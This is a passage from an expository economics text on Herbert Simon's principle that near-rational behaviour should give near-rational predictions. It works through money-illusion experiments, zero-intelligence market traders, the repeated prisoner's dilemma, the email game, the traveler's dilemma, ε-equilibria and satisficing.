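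The experimenters varied how payoffs were shown and whom the students played against. Some students saw their payoffs in real terms, meaning what they would actually earn. Others saw them in nominal terms, as real earnings multiplied by the others' average price, and had to divide by that price to find their real earnings. This made money illusion possible, the mistake of treating a larger sum of money as a larger real income even when prices have risen too. Some students played against three computers instead of three people. The computers always made the best reply to the student's price, and the student had a list of their responses. These sessions had 10 rounds before the cut and 10 after it.

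| Payoffs shown in | Other three players | Average price in the first round after the cut (equilibrium: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms | Computers | 6.0 |
| Nominal terms | Computers | 8.0 |
| Real terms | Students | 9.1 |
| Nominal terms | Students | 13.1 |

Playing against computers measures individual mistakes alone, and these were small. Every student with real payoffs adjusted immediately in these games, as did 80% of those with nominal payoffs. When students played one another, prices differed significantly from the equilibrium for two rounds with real payoffs and for twelve with nominal payoffs. Over the first ten rounds, groups with nominal payoffs lost 26% of what they could have earned, compared with just under 14% for groups with real payoffs. In the second round after the cut, nominal payoffs raised the average price by 0.4 among students facing computers and by 5.2, or 13 times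 as much, among students facing one another.

In the groups with nominal payoffs, 80% of the students' choices in the first ten rounds were exactly the best reply to the price they expected from the others. Prices fell slowly because the students expected them to. Judged only by whether people choose well given their beliefs, Simon's Y was close to true, even though the market was far from the predicted price. The model was wrong about the first dozen rounds, but prices eventually settled close to its prediction.

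The role of money illusion is disputed. Luba Petersen and Abel Winn (2014), in a comment also titled *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, ran experiments based on the same design and found no evidence that people choose high nominal payoffs over high real ones. They attributed most of the delay to the difficulty of the task. According to an earlier version of their work, *The Role of Money Illusion in Nominal Price Adjustment* (2012), people had to find an equilibrium among 1,800 payoffs. Fehr and Tyran (2014) replied that both sets of data show an important role for money illusion, since prices adjust much more slowly after a cut in the money supply than after an increase. Which mistake started the delay matters little for Simon's principle, because on either account people took longer to solve the problem together, though nearly all of them could solve it alone when the payoffs were in real terms.

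### The same experiment with substitutes

All the groups in that experiment played with complements. To find out how much this mattered, Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, ran two versions of a similar game with nominal payoffs. A player's best reply rose with the others' average price in one version and fell by the same amount in the other. Both versions had the same equilibrium, and misjudging the others' average price by a given amount reduced a player's payoff equally in both. This time they halved the money supply after 15 rounds, which lowered the equilibrium average price from 25 to 12.5.

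| After the cut | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price compared with equilibrium, first round | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Average expected price compared with equilibrium, first round | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price, first two rounds | 23% | 67% |
| Rounds in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

The mechanism in the formula explains part of the difference. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups of four in which some or all players always expect the last round's average price to continue. If all four do this, the group with substitutes and the group with complements both reach the new equilibrium only in the twelfth round. If one of the four is rational and allows for the others' mistakes, the group with substitutes reaches it in the third round and the group with complements in the eleventh.

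But the simulations could not reproduce the results with the same mix of players in both versions. The students with substitutes seemed to be more rational themselves. After the cut, 49% of them had rational expectations, compared with 26% of those with complements. Fehr and Tyran argue that sticky expectations cost players more in the game with substitutes. In a group where three players expect the old price to continue, one of them would misjudge the others' average price by 2 with complements and by 17 with substitutes, and the larger error is easier to notice and loses more money if repeated.

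If this is right, it complicates Simon's plan to observe individuals first and add up their behavior afterwards. How often people make a mistake depends partly on the market they are in, so an economist cannot measure the rate in one market and assume it is the same in another.

### Do random errors cancel out?

A common defence of maximization is that individual errors average out across a market. Statistics partly supports this. If n errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of s, their average has a typical size of s/√n. If 10,000 cafés each independently misprice coffee by about $1, with errors that average zero, the average price is off by about one cent. If each café also responds to the average price with b = 0.9, the error is ten times larger, but still only about 10 cents.

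The argument fails if the errors are mostly in one direction. In the first two rounds after the cut in Fehr and Tyran's second experiment, 75% of the choices with complements were above the equilibrium price and only about 2% were below it. Adding more students would not have brought the average closer to the equilibrium. Errors must also be independent. If the 10,000 cafés belong to 100 equally large chains and each chain sets one price, there are only 100 independent errors to average, and the typical error in the average rises from one cent to 10.

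Even errors that cancel exactly can change the total if people's actions are not proportional to their beliefs. In the running example, a baker who underestimates the cost of every loaf by $2 bakes 500 loaves instead of 300, and one who overestimates it by $2 bakes 100. Their average is still 300. But if no oven can hold more than 400 loaves, the first baker bakes only 400, and the average falls to 250. Economists usually assume in their models that each agent's expectations are correct, but often defend this by arguing that expectations are correct on average. Haltiwanger and Waldman's *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (1989) shows that these two assumptions typically lead to systematically different equilibria, and that the gap widens as agents' actions reinforce one another more strongly.

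Losses cannot cancel, because nobody can do better than their own best choice. Without the limit on the ovens, the two bakers together produce exactly what the model predicts, yet each loses $200. So the argument from averages can hold for output while the prediction about profits is badly wrong.

### Markets that work with irrational traders

Market predictions are sometimes nearly right even though the assumptions about individuals are badly wrong. The classic example is Gary Becker's 1962 argument that demand falls when a price rises, even if nobody is rational.

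Suppose shoppers each have $10 to spend on apples and pears, which cost $1 each, and they divide the money at random. On average they buy five apples. If the price of apples rises to $2, nobody can afford more than five, and the average falls to 2.5. The shoppers' loss of purchasing power explains only part of this fall. If each shopper also received another $5, enough to buy the old average basket of five apples and five pears, they could buy at most 7.5 apples and would buy 3.75 on average.

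Becker's argument predicts the direction of the change for the average shopper, but not what any one shopper will do, and it gives little idea of how large the change will be. With $10 to spend, shoppers who always eat one apple with one pear would cut back from 5 apples to 3.3, while shoppers who care only about the amount of fruit would buy no apples. If the price rose because of a $1 tax, the government would collect an average of $2.50 from each random shopper, $3.33 from each shopper who eats the fruits in pairs, and nothing from those who care only about the amount. Simon wanted a theory that could predict the effects of a tax, which requires knowing the size of the change as well as its direction.

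*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) reports that the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because the shoppers still take market prices as given. Taking prices as given leaves open where they come from.

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) let random traders set the prices as well. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade takes place when a bid and an offer meet. Each buyer has a value for the good and each seller has a cost. If a seller whose cost is $4 sells to a buyer who values the good at $6, the trade creates a gain of $2. The efficiency of the market is the total gain as a percentage of the largest possible one. Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders with programs that made random bids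 and offers and had no goals, learning or memory. With a single restriction, that no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost, efficiency was close to 100 percent. LiCalzi and colleagues (2011) describe this as similar to what human traders achieve.

Random trading wastes so little partly because the restriction rules out every trade that would reduce the total gain. Waste therefore arises mainly when the wrong people trade. Suppose the equilibrium price is $4. A seller with a cost of $9 can trade only with a buyer who bids at least that much, which is rare. A seller with a cost of $4.10 will more often take the place of one with a cost of $3.90, but that wastes only 20 cents. In a market with a possible gain of $100, efficiency would still be 99.8%.

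A market can be highly efficient even when the theory's other predictions are wrong. Suppose 10 buyers each value a loaf at $10 and 20 sellers can each bake one for $4. If the sellers were after profit, they would undercut one another until the price was about $4. Random traders would exchange loaves at prices scattered between $4 and $10. Every buyer would still eventually get a loaf, and each trade creates a gain of $6 whatever the price, so efficiency would be 100%. But the price and the division of the gains between buyers and sellers would be far from the prediction. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) distinguishes market outcomes that hardly depend on the traders' intelligence from those that are sensitive to it.

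These results partly support Friedman. They show that a prediction about a market can succeed even when Y is about as false as it could be, so evidence that managers do not calculate does not by itself refute the theory of the firm. But they do not support the claim that traders behave *as if* they were maximizing. The random programs do not, and anyone who inferred from the market's efficiency that they did would be wrong about everything else they do. The result also depends on the rule against trading at a loss, which is an assumption about individuals and is roughly true of people, who seldom knowingly do so. Gode and Sunder in effect used the method Simon had proposed, deriving part of Z from the no-loss rule and the rules of the auction.

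### How many irrational agents a prediction can survive

*Irrationality-proofness* by Michael Mandler (2013) sorts the predictions of market theory by the number of irrational agents needed to overturn them. The most famous prediction is that competitive markets are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A single irrational consumer can overturn it. Other predictions hold even when most agents are irrational. However many there are, the rational agents cannot all do at least as well, and some of them better, by leaving the market and trading only among themselves. And in a financial market without limits on trading, one rational trader is enough to eliminate any opportunity for a riskless profit.

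This classification concerns whether a prediction is exactly true, so it can make a prediction look more fragile than it is. If one shopper in a large city wastes 10 cents, the market is no longer Pareto efficient, but the prediction is wrong by only 10 cents.

Mandler also gives conditions under which Friedman's appeal to survival works. A market produces efficiently if it could not make more of one good without making less of another or using more resources. Irrational firms do not prevent this if the rational firms have technology at least as good and can expand without raising their cost per unit, because the rational firms then drive wasteful ones out of business. When cost per unit rises with output, a firm can earn a profit and use the profit to cover waste. For example, the bakery takes in $1,200 for its 300 loaves and spends $750 making them, so its owner could waste up to $450,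 less rent and other fixed costs, on employing relatives and still stay in business.

Government payments can have the same effect. Economists often recommend paying a fixed sum to firms that a reform would harm, on the grounds that the payment will not change what a profit-maximizing firm produces. Mandler points out that an irrational firm can use the money to keep producing inefficiently without going bankrupt. Two examples are the European Union's conversion of crop subsidies into fixed payments and the granting of carbon permits to firms that face a carbon tax. An economist who finds that an industry produces efficiently might conclude that its firms act as if they maximized profit and recommend such a payment, which could then remove the competitive pressure that had made the industry efficient.

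## Games in which a slight departure from rationality changes the prediction

In some games, the prediction for perfectly rational players is the opposite of what almost rational players may do. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma that two people play repeatedly, knowing in advance how many rounds there will be. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player's score depends on both choices:

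| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

### Backward induction

Defecting scores more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the other player does. If Ann and Bob play 100 rounds, they have no future cooperation to protect in round 100, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, so nothing they do then will affect round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same argument applies to round 98 and every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts that each will score 100 points, although they would have scored 300 each by cooperating throughout. It also predicts no cooperation in a game of a million rounds.

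In the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, the theory predicts that rational players will defect in every round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) calls this result disturbing. In the many experiments on the game, players commonly cooperate at least some of the time and score more than the theory predicts.

To be sure that defecting in round 99 won't hurt her later, Ann has to be sure that Bob will defect in round 100 whatever she does. In round 98, she also has to be sure that Bob is sure of the same thing about her. Extending the argument back to round 1 takes 99 such steps, and each one requires the players to be exactly rational.

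### Ignoring a gain of two points

An ε-equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing their own strategy alone. In an exact equilibrium, ε is zero. Roy Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) uses the idea to study firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and are satisfied with responses that are close to their best. Such firms can collude even though they know their industry will end.

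The same reasoning works for Ann and Bob. Suppose Bob cooperates until Ann defects, and then defects in every later round. If Ann always cooperates, she scores 300. If she defects only in round 100, she scores 302. If she first defects in round 99, she gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as cooperating in both rounds. Defecting earlier is worse. For example, defecting from round 90 onwards would earn her 15 points over those rounds instead of 33. Her best deviation therefore gains 2 points in total, or 0.02 a round. If both players use Bob's strategy and neither cares about 0.02 points a round, they can cooperate throughout.

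Tolerating a loss of 0.02 points a round can therefore raise the average score from 1 to 3, a change 100 times as large as the loss. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the ratio would be 10,000. Near a smooth maximum, an agent that loses at most ε stays within about √ε of the best action. No such limit holds for repeated games of every length, because players who tolerate a loss of ε a round, however small, can cooperate throughout any game of at least 2/ε rounds.

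Almost rational players won't necessarily cooperate, because defecting in every round is still an ε-equilibrium, and so is cooperating for the first 40 rounds and then defecting. The tolerance therefore replaces a definite prediction with a very wide range of possible outcomes.

Averaging the 2 points over the whole game also matters. In round 100 alone, they are the difference between scoring 3 and scoring 5. Suppose Ann and Bob reconsider before every round and refuse any choice that would lose them a point or more over the rounds that remain. In the last round, a player who cooperates scores at least a point less than by defecting, so both defect. Backward induction then works as before, however long the game is.

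### A slight doubt about the other player

Kreps and colleagues explained cooperation while assuming that rational players pursue every gain. In their main model, Bob thinks there is a small probability q that Ann can play only "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying Bob's move from the previous round. In fact Ann is rational and knows about Bob's doubt.

Suppose q is 1%. Bob can try cooperating until Ann defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If she plays tit for tat, he gains 2 points a round compared with mutual defection. If she doesn't, he loses at most 1 point, by cooperating once with a defector. With n rounds left, he can therefore expect to gain at least

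0.01 × 2n − 0.99 × 1

This is positive if at least 50 rounds remain, so in a long game Bob would try cooperating even if he expected a rational Ann to betray him at once.

Ann therefore has a reason to imitate tit for tat. If she defects while Bob is cooperating, he learns that she is rational. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. She gets 5 points once and 1 point a round after that. If many rounds remain, she does better by keeping Bob's doubt alive. Kreps and colleagues prove that she will certainly imitate tit for tat while more than a fixed number of rounds remain. With the scores used here, that number is

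6/q + 2

or 602 rounds when q is 1%. There can be several equilibria, but in those that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, nobody defects until about that point. The true number of rounds with defection may be much smaller, since Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose.

Ann and Bob can cooperate even when Bob knows that Ann is rational. In a variant of the model, Bob very likely knows this, but Ann isn't sure that he does. She imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he acts as if deceived because he also scores more that way. The deception can have further layers, in which Bob is unsure whether Ann knows that he knows. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as Ann's rationality is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated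 Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly in an experiment and found that it seemed to predict well.

But the result depends on what Bob suspects. Suppose he thinks Ann might enjoy mutual cooperation so much that she isn't tempted to defect, while both know that Bob has the ordinary scores. Kreps and colleagues report that both then defect throughout. If each has this suspicion about the other, they may cooperate until near the end, but equilibria without cooperation also exist.

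Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that a theorist who chooses the right kind of irrationality can make almost any outcome of a long game an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more than they could guarantee alone. The probability of irrationality can be as small as the theorist likes. Ann and Bob can each guarantee 1 point a round by always defecting. So in one possible outcome, Bob always cooperates and Ann defects every other round, which gives her an average of 4 points a round and him 1.5.

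One can therefore predict very little from the assumption that both players are almost certainly rational without also specifying how they would behave if they were not. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking whether the irrationality that supports it is plausible. An economist could also look for evidence about that irrationality, as Simon proposed to do for businessmen.

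### Whether the doubt shrinks or the game grows

Whether a small doubt matters depends on how long the game is. The table shows the share of rounds in which the theorem guarantees cooperation. It covers only equilibria for which no other equilibrium is better for both players.

| Bob's doubt | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 40% | 99.4% |
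| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 94% |

The guaranteed share approaches 100% along each row, as the game gets longer with the doubt held fixed. If the doubt shrinks while the length stays the same, as it does down each column, the share falls to zero. A zero in the table means only that the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation, but at any fixed length cooperation does disappear as the doubt goes to zero.

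A game of two rounds shows why. Both rational players defect in round 2, so a rational Ann has no reason to cooperate in round 1. If Bob cooperates in round 1, he scores 3 + 5 = 8 against tit for tat and 0 + 1 = 1 against a rational Ann. If he defects, he scores 5 + 1 = 6 or 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating is better only if

8q + (1 − q) > 6q + 2(1 − q)

which means that q must be more than one third. Any smaller doubt leaves the prediction for two rational players exactly as it was.

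Simon's principle therefore holds, in the sense of continuity, for a game of any given length, but no single tolerance for doubt works for every length. The prediction depends on the order of limits. It is no cooperation if the doubt goes to zero before the length goes to infinity, and almost complete cooperation if the length goes to infinity first. A real game has one length and one level of doubt, so an economist has to compare the two before calling either negligible.

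The same difficulty affects the infinitely repeated game, which economists often use as an idealization of long relationships. Backward induction cannot start in a game without a last round, and sufficiently patient players can cooperate forever. For exactly rational players, the infinite game is therefore a poor guide to any finite one, however long, much as the infinite cylinder misrepresented the long ellipsoid.

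The prediction for the infinitely repeated game can also change abruptly. In one version that Fudenberg and Maskin describe, players always defect if they value the next round less than half as much as the current one. If they value it exactly half as much, cooperating in every round becomes an equilibrium.

### The email game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in 1989 whose players are fully rational and almost have common knowledge of the facts. Two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose between A and B. On ordinary days, A is the better choice whatever the other does. On good days, they earn $2 each if both choose B, and anyone who chooses A earns nothing. Choosing B when the other chooses A costs $4 on any day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses a 51% chance of an ordinary day and a 49% chance of a good one.

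Only Lizzi can see what kind of day it is. On a good day, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, which confirms. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. The computers send 100 messages on average on a good day.

If the friends had common knowledge that the day was good, both choosing B would be an equilibrium. In the email game, they choose A however many messages they have exchanged:

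- If Joanna receives no message, the day is almost certainly an ordinary one, on which Lizzi chooses A. Joanna therefore chooses A.
- If Lizzi sends a message and gets no confirmation, either her message got lost or Joanna's reply did. Her message had to survive before the reply could get lost, so the first possibility is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. In that case, Joanna chooses A. Choosing B would therefore earn Lizzi at most 0.4975 × $2 − 0.5025 × $4, a loss of about $1, so she chooses A.
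- If Joanna confirms and hears nothing more, either her confirmation got lost or Lizzi's next message did. The first possibility is again slightly more likely, and in that case Lizzi chooses A. So Joanna chooses A.

The argument continues in the same way for any number of messages. It works even if only one message in a million gets lost, because the waiting player still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one step behind. Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that people would still choose A after a long exchange.

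### A better measure of almost common knowledge

The friends look very close to common knowledge if we count the layers of "she knows that I know." Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, in a reply that also appeared in 1989, proposed measuring closeness with probabilities. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives an equivalent definition that is easier to check. It requires an event that implies that everyone thinks the fact at least p likely and the event itself at least p likely.

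Suppose that a loudspeaker announces each good day once, and that each friend independently has a 1% chance of missing the announcement. Anyone who hears it is certain that the day is good and 99% sure that the other friend heard it too. Whenever both hear it, it is therefore common 0.99-belief that the day is good. If the other friend chooses B after hearing the announcement, a friend who hears it earns an average of 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $4 = $1.94 by choosing B.

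Neither friend knows that the other heard the loudspeaker, but Lizzi knows that Joanna knows the day is good as soon as Lizzi receives one email confirmation. The emails therefore give the friends more layers of knowledge than the loudspeaker does. But however many emails they exchange, a player who is waiting for a confirmation thinks it more than 50% likely that the other is a step behind. So it is never common p-belief that the day is good, for any p of one half or more.

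This measure restores continuity for strict equilibria, in which any player who switches alone is worse off. For every strict equilibrium, there is some p below 1 such that each player does best to play their part if the others are at least p likely to play theirs. For the friends, choosing B is best if the other is at least two-thirds likely to choose B, because 2p − 4(1 − p) is then at least zero. Oyama's slides prove that the players can play the strict equilibrium whenever the payoffs are common p-belief for that p. With the loudspeaker, this condition fails on a good day only if someone misses the announcement, so the friends can both choose B on at least 98% of good days. They could also both ignore the loudspeaker and choose A, since the theorem establishes only that the equilibrium with B exists.

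Monderer and Samet's measure fits the game closely, because the friends can agree to choose B after certain signals only if each friend who gets one of those signals thinks it likely enough that the other did too. The measure doesn't make the principle true by definition, though, because one can calculate how likely common p-belief is with the loudspeaker without first observing what the friends do.

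The right measure also depends on the question. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, agrees that common p-belief is the natural measure for testing whether an equilibrium survives small doubts about payoffs, but shows that a different one is relevant when players repeatedly adjust to one another's strategies. This measure follows a single chain, in which Ann thinks it likely that Bob thinks it likely that Ann thinks the fact likely, and so on. Common p-belief also requires both to believe at each step that both believe. The two measures are the same under certainty but can differ completely at any lower probability. For example, a fact can almost always meet the chain measure with a probability of 99% yet never be common 51%-belief.

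### The traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks the owner of each to state its value. The airline pays both owners the lower claim, but takes a penalty from the owner who claimed more and gives it to the one who claimed less.

Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran the game as an experiment in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999), with claims from 80 to 200 cents. If both players claim 200 and the penalty is 5 cents, either could claim 199 and receive 204. But then the other would want to claim 198, and so on down to 80. For any penalty of more than one cent, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 80.

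The players' claims depended heavily on the penalty. In the later rounds, the average claim was about 195 cents with a penalty of 5 cents and 186 with a penalty of 10. It was roughly 120 with a penalty of 20 and 140 with a penalty of 25. With a penalty of 50 it was about 85, and with a penalty of 80 it was about 81, both very close to the prediction.

The gain from undercutting explains much of this. When both players claim 200, one who switches to 199 gains 4 cents if the penalty is 5, and 79 cents if it is 80. So both claiming 200 is an ε-equilibrium if players ignore gains of 2% when the penalty is 5, but they would have to ignore gains of about 40% when it is 80.

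A slight doubt about the other player has a similar effect. Suppose a player thinks that the other will claim either 80 or 200. With a penalty of 5 cents, claiming 199 is better than claiming 80 if the other is more than about 4% likely to claim 200. With a penalty of 80 cents, the threshold is about 40%. Capra and colleagues accounted for the average claims with a model in which players usually, but not always, make the better choice, and each allows for the other's mistakes. These mistakes reinforce one another because a player who expects a higher claim from the other does better to claim more.

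The assumption of exact rationality gives the same prediction for all six penalties, but that prediction is accurate only when mistakes are expensive. An economist who tested the theory only with an 80-cent penalty would have found good evidence for it, and would have been badly wrong if they then used it to predict behavior with a 5-cent penalty.

### When "almost" implies "near"

An ε-equilibrium is *almost* an equilibrium, because nobody can gain much by changing strategy. That is different from being *near* one, which means that the players behave much as they would in some exact equilibrium. In *"Almost" implies "near"*, Anderson (1986) defined a formal language for saying that an object almost satisfies a property, and proved that any such object is near one that satisfies the property exactly. His examples include matrices, differential equations and the equilibria of competitive markets.

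In a game with finitely many players and choices, every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact equilibrium when ε is small enough. If this were false, there would be ε-equilibria, with ε shrinking to zero, that all stayed at least some distance d from every exact equilibrium. Each ε-equilibrium is given by the probabilities with which each player makes each choice. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so some of the ε-equilibria must get closer and closer to a limit. Payoffs depend continuously on the probabilities, so at the limit no player can gain by changing their behaviour. The limit is therefore an exact equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that the ε-equilibria all stayed at least d away from one.

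Payoffs must be continuous, and the set of possible behaviour must be closed and bounded. For example, if someone can name any whole number n and earns 1 − 1/n dollars, naming a million earns within a millionth of a dollar of the upper limit of one dollar. But a million isn't close to the best number, because there is no best number when a larger one always earns more.

A prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds meets the conditions, so players whose ε is small enough must almost always defect. The argument gives no idea of how small that is, because it only rules out the alternative. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, showed that the answer can be absurd. They construct games with three players and a single exact equilibrium, in which an ε-equilibrium can be almost as far from it as possible. A player might make a certain choice with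 a probability near 0 in one and near 1 in the other. This can happen even when ε is as small as

1 / 2^(2^m)

where m grows with the size of the game. If m is 10, ε is about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

Such small numbers come from repeated multiplication. Squaring one half ten times in a row gives 1/2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸. In the games that Etessami and Yannakakis construct, the equilibrium probabilities in effect carry out a calculation, and one player's choice depends on whether the result is above zero. If the result is as small as 10⁻³⁰⁸, an error of that size can reverse the choice.

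The problem is less severe in games with two players. Etessami and Yannakakis show that, for any desired closeness, one can choose an ε that guarantees it and whose number of digits grows only moderately with the size of the game. This ε may still be very small, but it can be written down.

Their result does not contradict Anderson's, because he considered a single game and let ε shrink, while they considered a series of ever larger games. The difference is again whether the game or ε is chosen first. Every game has a small enough ε, but no reasonable formula gives one that works for all games of a given size. They prove a similar result for prices, showing that even in an economy with a single equilibrium, it can be extremely hard to work out whether a good's price is near the bottom or the top of the possible range.

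Etessami and Yannakakis designed these games and economies to be difficult, so their proofs do not show that ordinary markets behave this way. The proofs do show that being almost in equilibrium does not, in general, guarantee being near an equilibrium. If an economist finds that no firm in an industry could gain more than a few dollars by changing its plans, the industry is almost in equilibrium. To conclude that its prices are near the predicted ones, the economist still needs an argument about that industry, such as the square-root formula for firms near a smooth maximum together with a limit on how strongly the firms react to one another.

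## Bounded rationality and Simon's own use of approximation

Simon accepted unrealistic premises only because scientists have limited power to compute. He thought the people they study are limited in the same way, and his theory of bounded rationality describes how such people choose. In his Nobel lecture, Simon joked that economists who insist on maximization relax that standard when they judge their own theories. They think that "businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice", where "satisfice" means to settle for what is good enough.

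Perfect rationality, as the lecture describes it, requires people to know all their alternatives, to know or be able to compute the consequences of each, and to compare those consequences on one consistent scale. Simon began to doubt this in 1934–35, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two organizations seemed to agree on the goals but kept arguing about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to the textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. But nobody could measure how much good a dollar did, and the two heads had incompatible ideas of what a playground was for. One saw a green space in a grey city, the other a place for children to play with adult guidance. They therefore had no definite number to approximate,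 unlike the baker who misjudges costs by 10 cents.

### Satisficing

A satisficer sets a standard, looks at alternatives one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. Simon called the standard an aspiration level. It rises when good alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One might object that the owner would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the owner has to accept or reject each before seeing the next.

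Suppose someone is looking for a flat and would score each one from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A maximizer views every flat on the market and takes the best. A satisficer takes the first flat that scores at least 90, or the best one if none does.

| Flats on the market | Chance that both choose the same flat | Average score, maximizer | Average score, satisficer | Average number of flats the satisficer views |
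|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 86% | 90.9 | 90.4 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 11% | 99.0 | 95.0 | 10 |

With three flats, the satisficer usually finds none that scores at least 90 and so compares all three, as the maximizer does. With 100 flats, about ten meet the standard, and the first of these that the satisficer sees is the best of the 100 only about one time in nine.

Even then, the satisficer loses only four points and saves 90 viewings. But an economist who assumed maximization would usually be wrong about which flat the person takes. The economist would also predict that the order of viewing makes no difference and that each flat has a 1% chance, whereas the satisficer takes the first flat 10% of the time.

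For some problems, satisficing loses nothing, however many options there are. A chess player who finds a move that forces a win cannot improve on it by searching further. Simon examined two positions from the middle of a game and estimated that the next eight moves by each side could go in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for clearly won positions, he could cut the search to fewer than 100 lines of play. The method depends on the player recognizing such positions, and some winning positions are not obvious.

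### Substantive and procedural rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon (1976) distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits a person's goals, given the conditions the person faces. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. An economist who assumes substantive rationality needs to know only the goals and the conditions, and can ignore psychology. To predict a procedurally rational choice, the economist also has to know how the person thinks.

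One of Simon's examples is the search for the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Given the prices and nutrient contents of the foods, only one answer is substantively rational. In 1945 the economist George Stigler found a diet that cost $39.93 a year, largely by trial and error. Two years later, clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the exact solution, a diet that cost $39.69. Stigler's diet was not substantively rational, but his procedure was a good one because it came within 24 cents of the optimum with far less work.

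Some problems are much harder, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours of 20 cities, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. For 30 cities it would need more than 100 trillion years. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of good procedures, not of best solutions. He was too pessimistic about this example, because mathematicians later found ways to avoid checking every tour, and in 2006 they solved a problem with 85,900 points exactly. Better methods therefore change which problems are too complex to optimize. Simon expected this, and thought that firms would behave differently as they adopted the new methods.

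Simon described two ways to cope with a problem that is too hard, and he counted both as satisficing. One can simplify the problem until an exact optimum is computable, or keep the realistic problem and look for a satisfactory answer.

Simon had used the first method himself. With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, he developed a rule for how much a factory should produce when future sales are uncertain. They assumed that costs were quadratic so, for example, missing a target by twice as much costs four times as much. With such costs, the best decision depends only on the average forecast, so the factory needs little data and little computing. They expected the best decision in the model to be a good one in the real factory, though they did not believe that real costs were exactly quadratic. This expectation applies the principle of continuity to advice instead of prediction.

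Simon added that one must justify the approximation in each case. Suppose demand for a factory's fans is equally likely to be 100 or 300, and the factory loses $1 on each unsold fan and $3 on each missed sale. Making 200 fans, the average demand, loses $200 on average, while making 300 loses only $100. The quadratic rule recommends 200 because it treats a shortage and a surplus of the same size as equally bad.

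Muth instead used the same special case to defend perfect rationality. He proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, an idea that became the theory of rational expectations. In his Nobel lecture, Simon noted the irony that Muth had built this theory on what others on the project team regarded as a satisficing shortcut.

### Why the principle does not protect maximization

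Simon thought perfect rationality was too far from the truth in complex situations for the principle of continuity to justify assuming it. "It is not a question of approximation," he said of economists' assumptions about firms, because they "do not even remotely describe the processes" by which people decide. He compared relying on these assumptions to using the law of fall in a vacuum to predict how a heavy body sinks in molasses.

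An argument about processes does not answer Friedman, who claimed only that firms act *as if* they calculated. Simon therefore also cited evidence about what people choose. In one experiment, subjects had to guess the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were X and 30% were O. Someone who always guesses X is right 70% of the time. Almost all subjects instead looked for patterns and guessed X about 70% of the time, which makes them right on only

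0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of their guesses. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists. Other experiments tested how people revise their beliefs. In some, subjects ignored what they already knew and relied entirely on new evidence, while in others they gave new evidence too little weight. An economist could not fix the theory by adding one standard correction, because the errors went in opposite directions.

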